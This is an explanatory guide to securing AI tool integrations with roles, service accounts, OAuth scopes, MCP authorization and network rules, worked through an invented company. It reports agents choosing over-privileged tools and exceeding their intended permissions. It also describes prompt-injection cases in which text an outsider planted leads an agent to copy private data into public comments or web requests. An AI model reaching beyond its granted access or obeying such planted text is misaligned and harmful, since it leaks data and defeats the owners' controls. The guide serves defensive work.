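# Access control for AI tool integrations: roles, service accounts and network policy

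## What an AI tool integration is and what the three kinds of control do

An AI tool integration is a connection that lets a language model read from or act on another system, such as a code host, a ticket queue, a chat workspace or a cloud account. Companies use these connections so that an assistant can answer from their own records or an agent can do work in those systems. An agent is a language model that chooses and makes a series of tool calls to carry out a task. A tool call is one request by the model to run a named operation with given arguments, such as "add a comment" with an issue number and some text.

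Access control determines which identities may do what to which objects, and most companies already use three kinds. Roles define what an identity may do inside a system. Service accounts give software its own identity, with credentials that an administrator can limit and withdraw. Network policy determines which machines can exchange traffic. These controls predate AI agents and were designed for human staff and programs with fixed code. An agent differs from both because it decides its actions as it runs, partly based on text it has just read.

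### The path of one tool call

Many integrations now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which AI applications find and call tools offered by a server. The AI company Anthropic released it in November 2024, and in 2025 the Model Context Protocol blog announced that Anthropic was donating it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, calls it the "de facto standard" for linking AI services. Other products use a connector, which is software a vendor has written for one target system. A call follows much the same path in both cases.

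*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a code host, that the work is done.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the labour among a host, its clients and the servers. The host is the application that the user has open, and it holds the whole conversation. Inside it runs one client for each server. A server offers tools and can run on the user's own machine or somewhere on the internet. In Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that governs calls, the exchange runs as follows:

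1. The client asks the server for its list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description and a schema for the arguments.
2. The host gives the model this list along with the user's request. The model's output names a tool and fills in the arguments. Nothing has happened in GitLab yet.
3. The host can show the proposed call to the user, who can deny it. The specification says that a human "should" always have this power, which is weaker than its "must".
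4. The client sends the call to the server, together with whatever credential the server requires.
5. The server turns the call into a request to GitLab and attaches a credential that GitLab accepts.
6. GitLab checks whether the account behind that credential may comment on that issue. It then adds the comment or returns an error, and the result goes back up the chain into the text that the model reads next.

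Some companies also put a gateway between the agent and its tools to check each call against a policy. The July 2026 version of the protocol makes this easier. According to Model Context Protocol's *2026-07-28 release candidate* (2026), a call over HTTP now carries headers that name the method and the tool, so a gateway can act on them without reading the body. Servers reject requests whose headers and body don't match.

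| Component | Credential it holds | Grounds on which it can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Model | None needed | None that anyone can rely on |
| Host and client | The one for the server | The user's denial, or a rule in the host |
| Gateway, if there is one | Depends on the set-up | The tool, the caller or the arguments break a policy |
| MCP server or connector | The one for the target system | A missing scope, an invalid input, too many calls |
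| Target system | None; it verifies the server's | The account lacks the permission |

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification requires servers to implement access controls, and it lets a server list only the tools that the caller's credential permits. The quality of the server's check depends on who wrote it, and the NSA reports that many implementations omit authentication altogether. The target system's check is generally a better basis for access control, because it still applies when a script obtains the same credential and bypasses the host, the gateway and the MCP server.

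### Roles, permissions and sessions

In role-based access control (RBAC), administrators attach permissions to roles, and an identity gets them by holding a role. NIST's *Role-Based Access Control*, a page from the US standards institute, credits the original model to Ferraiolo and Kuhn in 1992. The version most useful here comes from Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*. Their base model has four sets: users U, roles R, permissions P and sessions S. Two relations connect them:

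- UA ⊆ U × R records which users hold which roles.
- PA ⊆ P × R records which permissions belong to which roles.

A session s belongs to exactly one user and has a set of active roles, roles(s), drawn from the roles which that user holds. The permissions available in the session are the union of the permissions of its active roles:

perms(s) = ⋃ { p : (p, r) ∈ PA }, taken over all r in roles(s)

So the system allows a request if at least one role active in the session holds the permission, and refuses it otherwise. Suppose the agent's account holds a "commenter" role, which can read issues and comment on them, and a "release manager" role, which can merge code. In a session where only "commenter" is active, an attempt to merge fails. If both roles are active it succeeds, because roles add up and none of them subtracts. (The base model has no negative permissions. Many real products do have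 explicit denials, and an identity's effective permissions are what remains once every grant, limit and denial has been applied.)

Sandhu and colleagues say that a "user" could be an autonomous agent, but for simplicity they consider only human beings. In their base access-control model, the user decides which roles to activate, so a careful person can leave a powerful role off until a job needs it. This seems to offer very little protection if the AI model inside an agent can switch roles itself, because any text that changes the model's output can also change the active roles. The host or an administrator therefore has to choose which roles are active.

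They also distinguish roles from groups on practical grounds. On a Unix system, it's easy to look up who belongs to a group, but finding out what the group can access may require searching the entire file system. With a proper role, it should be about equally easy to find out who belongs to it and what it can access.

The usual rule for deciding what a role should contain is least privilege, meaning that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. Least privilege is one of eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975, on a page that Levchenko (2017) reproduces in *Principles* for a security course.

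Two of the other principles apply directly to tool calls. Fail-safe defaults means that the system refuses access unless it has been explicitly permitted. The argument is that a mistake in a list of permitted things usually blocks someone, who complains, while a mistake in a list of forbidden things allows access and may go unnoticed. MCP servers can change their tool lists over time, so a company that blocks only the tools it considers dangerous has in effect approved every tool the server adds later. An allowlist avoids this problem because it permits only the tools on it. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object, and that reusing the result of an earlier check calls for caution.

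RBAC makes least privilege possible but doesn't guarantee it, as Sandhu and colleagues point out, because an administrator can define a role that is far too broad. Agents make this harder because nobody knows which permissions a task needs until the user types the request. For the comment on issue 745, Christodorescu and colleagues conclude that the agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box in GitLab. The next request may be for a summary, which needs no writing at all. An administrator who defines a role in advance has to cover everything users might reasonably ask for, so the role will be wider than almost any single task requires.

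### Service accounts, tokens and scopes

A service account belongs to software rather than a person. For example, a nightly backup may log in as "backup" rather than as the administrator who wrote the script. The backups then continue when she leaves the company, and the logs record her actions separately from the script's. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, define a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and therefore as "the unit of accountability". An integration without its own account is hard to hold accountable in this sense. The main alternative is delegated access, in which software acts with some or all of a particular user's permissions.

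Software usually sends an access token with each request instead of a password. The token is a string that the receiving system accepts as evidence of what the sender may do. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, so it matters where they end up.

A scope is a named limit on what a token may be used for. When someone connects a scheduling app to a work account, the app may receive a token that can read the calendar but can't send mail, even though the account's owner can do both. Scopes normally restrict an account's permissions and don't add to them. A token with a "write" scope can't write if the account behind it can't, so the software can do only what both the account's permissions and the token's scopes allow.

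The overlap can still be large, because many scopes specify a kind of operation without limiting which objects it applies to. For example, if an account can read and edit forty projects, a read-only token for that account can't edit any of them but can still read all forty.

### Network segmentation and egress rules

Segmentation divides a network into parts and restricts the traffic between them. On guest wifi, for example, a visitor's laptop can reach the web but not the payroll server. A company can likewise place the machine that runs an agent where it can reach the ticketing system but has no route to the production database. If a database password leaks into the agent's working files, it can't be used from that machine. The NSA makes a similar recommendation for MCP, which is to deliberately separate data from the environments that process it.

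Egress is network traffic that leaves the place where the agent runs, and egress rules restrict where that traffic can go. A shop's card terminal, for example, might be able to connect only to the payment processor. Saltzer and Schroeder called the underlying aim confinement, which means that a borrowed program has access to data but cannot release it.

Network rules cover cases that roles miss. An agent that can run code may open a connection that passes through no tool or MCP server, and roles in the ticketing system do not restrict that connection. But a basic egress rule filters traffic only by destination. If it lets the agent reach GitLab to post a comment, it also lets the agent post a confidential file there.

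### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection occurs when a model follows text in the material it reads as if that text were an instruction from its user. If the user now asks for a summary of issue 745, the model receives the request and the issue's text as one stream, and anyone who can write in the issue can supply part of that text.

Developers have tried to detect such text, to mark outside material as data, and to train models to give the user's instructions priority. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes all of these as attempts to add a distinction between instruction and data to a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two". ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency as saying that the problem may never be completely mitigated.

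Users often want an agent to follow instructions it finds while doing a task. Christodorescu and colleagues give the case of an agent that reads issue 745, finds that it depends on another issue and summarises both. Tool descriptions also have to change a model's behaviour, or the model couldn't use the tools. The researchers distinguish a helpful adjustment from an attack by where the text came from and how far it changes the task, but an agent often has no reliable way to establish the source.

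The credential turns this from a nuisance into an access control problem. Hardy named the pattern in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler that collected usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so administrators had given the compiler permission to write to any file in that directory. Users could also tell the compiler where to put debugging output. One user supplied the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission and let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

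Hardy concludes that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and had no way to specify which one it was using for which file. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when someone granted the extra permission. A confused deputy is a program led to use its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. In SC Media's *How the ‘Confused Deputy Problem’ has made a comeback*, Morey Haber of BeyondTrust, a company that sells privileged-access software, describes a modern version that doesn't require AI: a build script that runs under a powerful service account and passes on a user's parameters unchecked.

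An agent that holds a credential and reads outsiders' text fits the pattern closely. Say its token can read a company's private projects and comment on public issues. A stranger can write in a public issue but can't open the private projects. If the stranger's text changes what the model does next, the agent may fetch a private file and post its contents. GitLab will allow each call because the token is valid for both.

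Hardy's remedy was the capability, a single object that both identifies a file and authorizes a program to write to it. The compiler would use the user's capability to write the user's output and its own to write the statistics. The Record, reporting on the NCSC's advice, notes that the traditional fixes for confused deputies don't apply to language models. This is probably because a programmer can specify in a compiler's code which authority goes with which file, but a model has no comparable place to reliably record who each sentence came from.

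Christodorescu and colleagues observe that if a check correctly denies access 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the other 1%, so robust systems rely on deterministic enforcement at several layers. The case for using older controls on AI integrations rests on a similar premise, that a permission enforced outside the model will hold whatever calls the model produces. For example, if the token doesn't have permission to read private projects, the text in issue 745 can't give it that permission.

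But a permission limits only the kind of action, so permission to comment covers a comment with a password pasted into it as well as an honest status update. Sandhu and colleagues placed the control of sequences of operations outside the scope of RBAC, and agents produce such sequences. An agent whose role lets it read private projects and comment on public issues can therefore copy private text into a public comment, and the RBAC model has no way to represent that combination. The NCSC advises reducing the likelihood and impact of prompt injection without counting on a cure, and considering leaving out the language model where a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*.

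## Listing what each integration can reach

The first step in limiting AI tool integrations is to list what each one can reach. The list shows which connections have wider permissions than their work requires, and where an agent could use several connections together to move private text from one system to a place where outsiders can read it.

The example from here on is Norbury, an invented company that sells invoicing software and publishes part of its code. Norbury has connected one AI assistant to its code host, ticketing system, chat workspace and production logs. Staff ask it to sort issues, answer customers, summarise the week's work and look into errors.

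### What to record

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other government cyber agencies, advises companies to keep a registry of agents and tie each agent's identity to authorised roles. It also advises them to regularly compare the registry with the agents actually running, and to refuse access to any agent or key that isn't registered.

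A workable registry has one row per connection, with a note of which agent uses it. This is Norbury's row for the ticketing system:

| Field | What to write down | Norbury's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The person who approved the access | Head of support |
| Identity | The account that the target system sees | A service account, "assistant" |
| Credential and expiry | The kind of token and the date it stops working | API token, no expiry date |
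| Scopes | The limits as the target system lists them | Read and write tickets |
| Reachable data | Everything the account and token together can open | All customer and internal tickets |
| Outsiders whose text it reads | Anyone outside the company who can write there | Any customer with a ticket |
| Who can see what it writes | The widest audience for each kind of output | Customers for replies, staff for notes |

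The target systems are the best place to start, because every credential has to work there. An administrator can export a list of the installed apps, service accounts and tokens from each system, then look for each one's owner. Jason Meller of 1Password, which sells access-management products, argues in Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* that whoever authorized the agent's access is accountable, regardless of who typed the prompt. The company probably shouldn't keep a connection that nobody will take responsibility for.

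Reachable data usually takes the longest to fill in. The administrator can copy scopes from a settings page but has to work out the effective permissions, ideally by signing in as the account and seeing what it can open. The six agencies give the example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. The scope might be labelled "read calendar" whether the bot can read everyone's meetings or only that person's.

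The list also goes out of date. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company checks a procurement agent's permissions only when it deploys the agent. Other agents later come to rely on it, and an attacker who compromises a minor tool in its workflow gains the procurement agent's power to change contracts and approve payments.

### Connections that an export misses

Employees can often connect an outside app to their work accounts themselves. Many services handle this through OAuth, a standard in which the user approves an app and the app receives a token instead of the user's password. The company may have no contract with the app's maker, in which case its purchasing records won't show the connection.

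Vercel, a cloud hosting company, had a connection like this. The AI company Context.ai said in a statement quoted in The Hacker News' *Vercel breach tied to Context AI hack* (2026) that at least one Vercel employee had signed up for its office suite with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel wasn't a Context.ai customer. *Third-party AI hack triggers Vercel breach, internal environments accessed* (Paganini, 2026) reports that an attacker used a compromised token to enter the employee's Google Workspace account, then reached parts of Vercel's internal systems and exposed a limited amount of customer-related data. According to Trend Micro, both companies confirmed the entry into the account, but the alleged sale of Vercel's data is unverified.

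An administrator can look for these grants, which may be numerous and broad, in the list of apps that users have approved. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found in a user study that people still grant agents too much access, and become less willing to grant it after an agent makes mistakes. This suggests that users will tend to grant more permissions to an assistant that works well, whether or not its access is safe.

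Developers can also add MCP servers by editing a file on their own machines, such as `.cursor/mcp.json` for the code editor Cursor. They have many to choose from. *Ads for Agents* (2026) contacted 332,130 possible MCP addresses without logging in, and 101,363 answered and listed what they offered. If a local connection uses the developer's own token, the code host records its calls as the developer's, and an export of service accounts leaves it out. The company therefore has to search laptops for these files. It should also search its repositories, since some of the servers in the study were found through configuration files on GitHub.

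Other agents come built into products the company already uses, and a user may be able to switch them on without installing anything. The Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit industry body, reports that 82% of organizations in one survey had unknown agents running. According to Claw Times, 51% found them in internal automation and scripting, 47% on language-model platforms, and 40% in online software with built-in automation. Token Security, a security vendor, sponsored the survey of 418 IT and security professionals, according to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*.

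### How common excess access is

1Password surveyed 1,000 full-time staff at US firms with at least 250 employees in May and June 2026. Half worked in IT or security and half were developers. *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance* (Atwell, 2026) reports that 71% said agents could reach sensitive data, such as customer information or HR records. At 41% of organizations, agents were reaching data they weren't approved to access. Across the types of data surveyed, agents reached roughly twice as much as the companies allowed.

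1Password sells products for this problem, which is a reason for caution. The answers are also estimates. A third of the IT and security staff had no idea how many agents or other non-human identities their company used, so they couldn't reliably say what those agents could reach.

Other surveys support the same conclusion but have similar ties to vendors. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026), which the access vendor Aembit hosts, 74% of respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than they need. The security vendor Zenity commissioned the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), in which 53% of organizations reported agents exceeding their intended permissions.

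Academic measurements are more independent but narrower in scope. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an analysis of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs), which found that 99.8% had more permissions than they needed. It also cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases even though a less privileged one would have been enough. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) describes the same tendency across many mainstream models, though only in simulation and on tasks that any of several tools could complete.

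This evidence makes widespread excess access plausible, but it doesn't confirm the 41% figure. It also shows that an agent may use a permission its task doesn't require.

### The lethal trifecta

Some permissions are much more dangerous together than apart. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, uses that name for an agent that combines:

- access to private data;
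- exposure to untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control;
- a way to communicate externally that could carry data to the attacker.

The agent in the earlier GitLab example could read untrusted content in public issues, read private data in private projects, and send data out through public comments. The theft fails if any one of these is missing, because without untrusted content the attacker can't influence the agent, without private data there is nothing to steal, and without an outward channel the data stays inside.

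A single connection can be enough to expose private data. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* describes an official GitHub server with permission to read public issues, read the user's private repositories and open public pull requests (proposed code changes that anyone can see).

Single tools rarely have all three capabilities. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers. They used a language model and human reviewers to classify the tools by description, then ran the suspect ones in a real host application. They confirmed that 487 tools bring in outside text, 406 read private data and 190 can send data out. Only 2 did all three, and 1,043 of the 1,062 confirmed tools did just one. A company that approves tools one at a time could therefore give an agent all three capabilities without noticing, so the list has to group all the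 connections that one agent uses.

The ways an integration can send data out are the easiest part of the list to overlook. Willison discusses Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could send email to its user's own inbox without approval. Those messages could load images from external sites, and the image requests could carry data out, even though the permission looks internal. Notion's agent had a search tool that accepted full web addresses, so permission to search the web also let the agent send text to a site chosen by someone else.

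People disagree about whether better models will make the combination safe. In August 2026, Willison discussed a test of 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in Claude Code's auto mode, which lets the coding agent work without a person approving each step. Willison wanted more independent confirmation and doubted that the mode could stop a malicious software package. Even if all 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4%. Removing one of the three capabilities gives protection that doesn't depend on this rate.

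### Counting the paths

Willison's test has a yes-or-no answer. A simple count also shows how much a company would have to change. If an agent reads *u* untrusted sources and *p* private sources, and has *c* outward channels, then:

paths = u × p × c

Norbury's assistant reads 3 untrusted sources: public issues, customer tickets and chat shared with customers. It also reads 4 private sources: private repositories, internal tickets, internal chat and production logs. It can send data out through 4 channels: public comments, customer replies, shared chat and web requests. There are therefore 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 possible paths, such as from a public issue through a private repository to a public comment.

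The number of paths is the product of the number of items in each column, so removing one item leaves most of the paths in place. If Norbury closes web requests with a network rule, the assistant still has 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 paths. To reach 0, Norbury would have to empty a whole column, but the assistant needs something from each column to do all its current jobs.

Norbury can instead give the jobs to four agents, each with its own connections. It then counts each agent's paths separately and adds them up. In this table, web requests count only as an outward channel.

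| Agent | Untrusted sources | Private sources | Outward channels besides the web | Paths, web closed | Paths, web open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue labeller | Public issues | None | Labels on public issues | 0 | 0 |
| Reply drafter | Customer tickets | Internal tickets | None; a person sends the reply | 0 | 1 |
| Summary poster | None | Private repositories, internal tickets, internal chat | None; it posts to internal chat | 0 | 0 |
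| Log reader | None, unless logs contain outsiders' text | Production logs | None; it reports to staff | 0 | 0 or 1 |

With web requests closed, there are no paths. With them open, the drafter has one, from a customer's ticket through an internal ticket to the web. The log reader has another if the logs contain text that outsiders typed, such as the contents of a web form. Norbury gives up some convenience, since no agent now comments on public issues or takes part in the chat shared with customers. It could instead keep the single assistant and block particular combinations with data flow rules, but those rules would have to cover all 48 paths.

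The zeros depend on the agents staying separate. If staff paste a customer's words into an internal ticket, or the drafter saves its drafts in one, the summary poster reads text from outsiders. With web requests open, it has 1 × 3 × 1 = 3 paths. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using separate agents for different functions and strictly controlling what one agent can pass to another. The drafter's zero also depends on the person who sends the reply noticing anything private in the draft.

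Every path adds one to the count, however serious the leak would be. A path to production logs that contain passwords deserves attention before several paths to old meeting notes. The count also leaves out harms other than data theft. For example, a stranger's text could lead the issue labeller to apply the wrong labels, or to close issues if its account can do that.

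## Choosing the identity a tool acts under

Norbury's list shows which account each connection uses now. The next step is to decide which account it should use. There are three common choices, and each gives the tool different effective permissions, written here as P:

- **The user's own delegated access.** The tool can do what the person making the request can do, which is P(user).
- **A shared service account.** The tool can do the same things for everyone, which is P(service).
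- **A separate agent identity limited by the user.** The tool can do only what the agent and the requesting user are both allowed to do, which is P(agent) ∩ P(user).

Delegated access gives the agent a token instead of the person's password, so the target system can at least apply scopes and withdraw the token separately. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, describes password sharing with agents as a common pattern that leaves gaps in accountability. The target system may be unable to tell the agent from the person when both use the same password.

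### One request under each identity

Leila joined Norbury's support team last month. A customer complains that its March invoice was wrong, and Leila asks the assistant what happened and how to reply. Three tickets are relevant: the customer's complaint, an internal support ticket about a rounding bug, and a restricted security ticket about a suspicious login to the customer's account. Leila can't open the security ticket, but the head of support can.

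| Permission | Leila, P(user) | Shared account, P(service) | Agent's own role, P(agent) | Agent working for Leila, P(agent) ∩ P(user) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read customer tickets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read internal support tickets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read restricted security tickets | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read Leila's HR requests | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Send replies to customers | Yes | Yes | No | No |

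With delegated access, the assistant reads the first two tickets and explains the bug. The ticketing system denies it access to the security ticket, as it would deny Leila. But the assistant could also read her HR requests and send a reply in her name, although answering her question requires neither. If text in the customer's ticket changes what the model does, an attacker could use those permissions.

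With the shared account, the ticketing system checks only whether "assistant" may read the security ticket, and it may. The model receives all three tickets and mentions the suspicious login in its answer, so Leila learns about an investigation that Norbury meant to keep from her. The ticketing system enforced its rules correctly, but this is the confused deputy problem again, with an ordinary employee in place of the attacker.

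The permissions that users can borrow in this way are those in P(service) but not in P(user). A shared account therefore avoids the leak only if every user already has all of its permissions:

P(service) ⊆ P(u), for every user u

A shared account that reads only the company handbook meets this condition. A support team account could too, if it read only customer tickets and internal support tickets. Telling the model to keep security tickets secret gives much weaker protection, because the model has already received their text and only its behaviour keeps that text from Leila.

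With the separate agent identity, Leila gets the same explanation of the bug, but the agent can't read her HR requests or send the reply. If the head of support asks the same question, the agent can also read the security ticket. In both cases, the agent can do only what both the user's permissions and its own role allow.

When a user is present, the best of the three choices is usually to limit the tool to permissions that the user and the agent both have, but some component has to work out which those are. Some code hosts do this for apps that act for a signed-in user. Elsewhere, a company can approximate it with a delegated token whose scopes match the agent's job, although a scope such as "read tickets" may not be able to exclude HR requests. An MCP server can also check the user's permissions before it uses the agent's account, but a bug in the server or an outdated copy of the permissions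 would then expose data the user isn't allowed to see, as a shared account does.

The intersection also checks one object at a time. None of the three formulas covers whether a user may see an answer that combines data from several sources, a question Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) raise in the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. For example, Leila may be allowed to open any of 500 customer tickets, but Norbury would rather not give her a ranked list of the customers most likely to leave.

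### Logs, departing staff and jobs without a user

The choice of identity also affects what investigators can find out later. With delegated access, the ticketing system may record Leila's name both for her own clicks and for the agent's calls. NIST warns that this undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who carried out an action. With a shared account, the log shows "assistant" for every request, so investigators have to match its entries with the host application's records to find out who asked.

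If an agent has its own identity, logs can record both its name and the user's. In a comment on the NIST post, a reader from Atsign, which makes identity software for agents, wants logs to show that Alice's agent acted on her authority, rather than that Alice did it. Many target systems have only one field for the account, so the MCP server or gateway has to log the user's name with a request number that also appears in the target system's log.

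When Leila leaves, closing her account should end any delegated access. Norbury should test this, because some systems may let a personal key outlive its creator's login. Any scheduled report that relied on her access will stop too. The shared account keeps working, but so does any copy of its key that she kept. With the separate identity, closing her account empties P(user) and therefore the intersection, so the agent can no longer act for her but continues to work for everyone else.

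Some jobs start with no user present, such as Norbury's summary poster, which runs every Friday at five. Delegated access requires somebody's stored token, so the summary might run with the head of engineering's permissions and post her private projects to a channel of forty people. A shared account can run scheduled jobs without a user, which is probably one reason companies choose it. The intersection has no P(user) for these jobs. If the software treats P(user) as empty, the job can't do anything, and if it leaves P(user) out, the job gets everything in P(agent).

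A better substitute is the group of people who will see the result:

P(job) = P(agent) ∩ P(reader 1) ∩ … ∩ P(reader n)

An administrator can give the summary poster a role that covers only what everyone in the channel can open. The role then needs checking only when the channel's membership changes, rather than every Friday.

Norbury can therefore use different arrangements for its four agents. The reply drafter and the log reader each answer a particular person, so that person's permissions should limit what they can do. The issue labeller and the summary poster start by themselves, so each gets its own service account with a narrow role. If the ticketing system can't combine two identities, delegated access with narrow scopes is a reasonable second choice for the drafter. An attacker could misuse more access than with the intersection, but Leila still wouldn't see the security ticket.

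### What MCP requires

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) version of 28 July 2026 includes rules, set out in *Authorization*, for how a client gets permission to call a server. Authorization is optional, but servers that support it over HTTP "should" follow the rules, which build on OAuth 2.1, a draft update to the OAuth standard. An administrator therefore can't assume that a server checks who is calling just because it supports MCP.

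On a server that follows the rules, a login usually goes like this:

1. The client calls the server without a token. The server refuses, tells the client where to find its authorization server (the service that issues tokens), and should list the scopes the client needs.
2. The client opens the authorization server's page in the user's browser. Its request names the MCP server and the scopes it wants.
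3. The user signs in and approves, and the client receives an access token.
4. The client sends the token with every request, and the MCP server checks it.

The client has to name the MCP server so that the token works only there. Model Context Protocol requires each MCP server to verify that the authorization server issued the token for it and to reject any other token. If Leila connects to a dishonest chat server, its operator shouldn't be able to use her token at the ticketing server. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), this protection depends on the authorization server supporting it, but clients must name the MCP server either way.

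The July version also makes it harder to trick a client that deals with several authorization servers. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, explains that a client must now check the issuer's name whenever a login response includes one. If the name is wrong, the client stops before sending the login code anywhere.

MCP servers also may not forward a client's token to another system, so if Norbury's server receives a token from Leila's client, it needs a different credential for the ticketing system. MCP's login rules don't determine whose credential that is. It could be a delegated token for Leila or the old shared API token. With the shared token, the ticketing system still treats the request as coming from "assistant" and may return the security ticket, even though Leila signed in correctly to the MCP server. Before approving a server, an administrator should therefore find out which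 account it uses in the target system and whether that account changes with the user.

Under the Model Context Protocol, local servers, which run on the user's machine and exchange messages directly with the host application, should instead take credentials from their environment, meaning the settings the program receives when it starts. A developer may well put a personal token there, and the server then acts with the developer's own permissions. In that case, how the company stores the token and how long it lasts matter a great deal.

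### Step-up authorization

A client doesn't have to ask for every scope at the first login. Under step-up authorization, it starts with a few and asks for more when a call fails. Suppose the reply drafter has a token with the scope `tickets:read`, and Leila asks it to add an internal note. The exchange is as follows:

1. The server refuses the call with an "insufficient scope" error that lists what the operation needs, here `notes:write`.
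2. The client combines that scope with the scopes it requested earlier.
3. It asks the authorization server for a new token with the combined set, which may require Leila's approval.
4. It tries the call again, and gives up after a few failures.

If Sₙ is the set of scopes after n step-ups and Cₙ is the set that the server listed in the latest error, then:

Sₙ = Sₙ₋₁ ∪ Cₙ

The client keeps its old scopes because Model Context Protocol lets servers list only the scopes for the current operation, and a client that requested just those would lose the ability to do its other work. But combining old and new scopes never removes any. If the drafter needs `tickets:close` on Wednesday, it will request all three scopes from then on, even on a Friday when Leila only wants it to read.

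The rule also refers to scopes that the client has previously *requested*, which may include some that the user refused. A client that follows this literally will request a refused scope again the next time it needs a different one. The authorization server can still reject the request, and a delegated token can't exceed Leila's own permissions. Her approval is a weaker limit because, according to NIST, frequent prompts lead people to click "allow" automatically so that they can continue working.

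The initial set of scopes can also be too broad. If a server doesn't specify which scopes a call needs, the client requests every scope in the server's published list. In the Model Context Protocol, that list is meant to contain only the scopes needed for basic use, but a careless developer may include every scope the server supports.

The step-up procedure doesn't reduce the set of scopes again, so the company has to arrange this itself. If the client keeps a record of its scopes, the host can clear it at the end of each task and begin the next one with the original set. A short token lifetime isn't enough, because the client may use that record to request all its old scopes when the token expires. An administrator can also limit the scopes that the authorization server will grant a given client, which works even if the client is badly written. For rare and risky operations, such as closing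 tickets in bulk, the company can use a separate client with its own token, so that the everyday token doesn't include the permission.

A client acting for a user "should" attempt the step-up, but one acting on its own behalf may stop instead. Stopping is probably better for the Friday summary, since nobody is there to judge whether the new scope makes sense. The failure also alerts an administrator that the job has changed.

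### Letting the company's identity provider decide

In the standard login, each employee approves each server separately. This is slow, and the company can't centrally control what people connect. An employee may also sign in to a work tool with a personal account. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (2026) announced in June that an extension to address these problems was stable. The extension moves the approval decision to the identity provider, the service employees use to sign in to their work applications.

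In this setup, Leila signs in to the assistant through Norbury's identity provider, which checks whether her groups and roles allow her to use the ticketing server. If they do, it gives the client a signed statement of who she is, addressed to that server's authorization server. In Anthropic's description of the flow, the authorization server checks the signature, the expiry date, the intended recipient and whether the statement comes from the issuer registered for that company. It then issues its own access token, and Leila never sees a consent screen for the ticketing server.

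The Agentic AI Foundation describes how access can follow a person's roles as they join, change departments and leave. This makes access much easier to manage. If an employee moves to sales, an administrator changes their group once instead of searching every server for their approvals.

But the identity provider decides only whether Leila can reach the ticketing server. It doesn't normally know about individual tickets, so the server or the ticketing system still has to block her from the security ticket. Atlassian, whose server supports the extension, says the target's authorization server still controls access tokens. If Norbury's server uses the shared API token after this login, Leila can still get the security ticket, even though the identity provider approved her connection correctly.

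When somebody leaves, their access may also take time to end. In Anthropic's flow, tool calls go straight to the MCP server with a token the server already accepts, without contacting the identity provider again. Closing Leila's account prevents new tokens from being issued, but an existing one may work until it expires or the server revokes it. Norbury should ask how long an existing token could keep working.

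The extension works only if the identity provider, the client and the server's authorization server all support it, as the Model Context Protocol group coordinating its adoption points out. At the June announcement, Okta was the only supported identity provider. Supported clients included Claude and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code, and supported servers included Asana, Atlassian, Figma and Linear. The extension doesn't cover local servers that use a personal token in a settings file, so Norbury still has to look for those.

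### Whether agents need their own identity type

In many systems, giving an agent its own identity just means creating another service account. People disagree about whether that is enough or whether agents need a type of identity separate from those used for people and ordinary software.

The argument for service accounts is that agents are software, and administrators already know how to create, limit and disable accounts for software. A new type of account would be of little use until the target systems supported it. The NIST post lends this argument some support, describing the current problems as mostly old ones and saying that existing delegation methods can handle many uses of agents. It names OAuth as one available tool, along with SPIFFE, a framework that gives running programs cryptographic identities.

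The argument for a new identity type for agents is that a service account usually represents one program doing one job. An agent may work for Leila at ten o'clock and the head of support five minutes later, then pass part of the task to a second agent that exists for thirty seconds. A typical service account has nowhere to record who launched the agent, whom it is working for or when the task ends. A new type would also let an administrator set one rule for all agents, such as a ban on approving refunds, without picking them out from hundreds of backup and reporting scripts.

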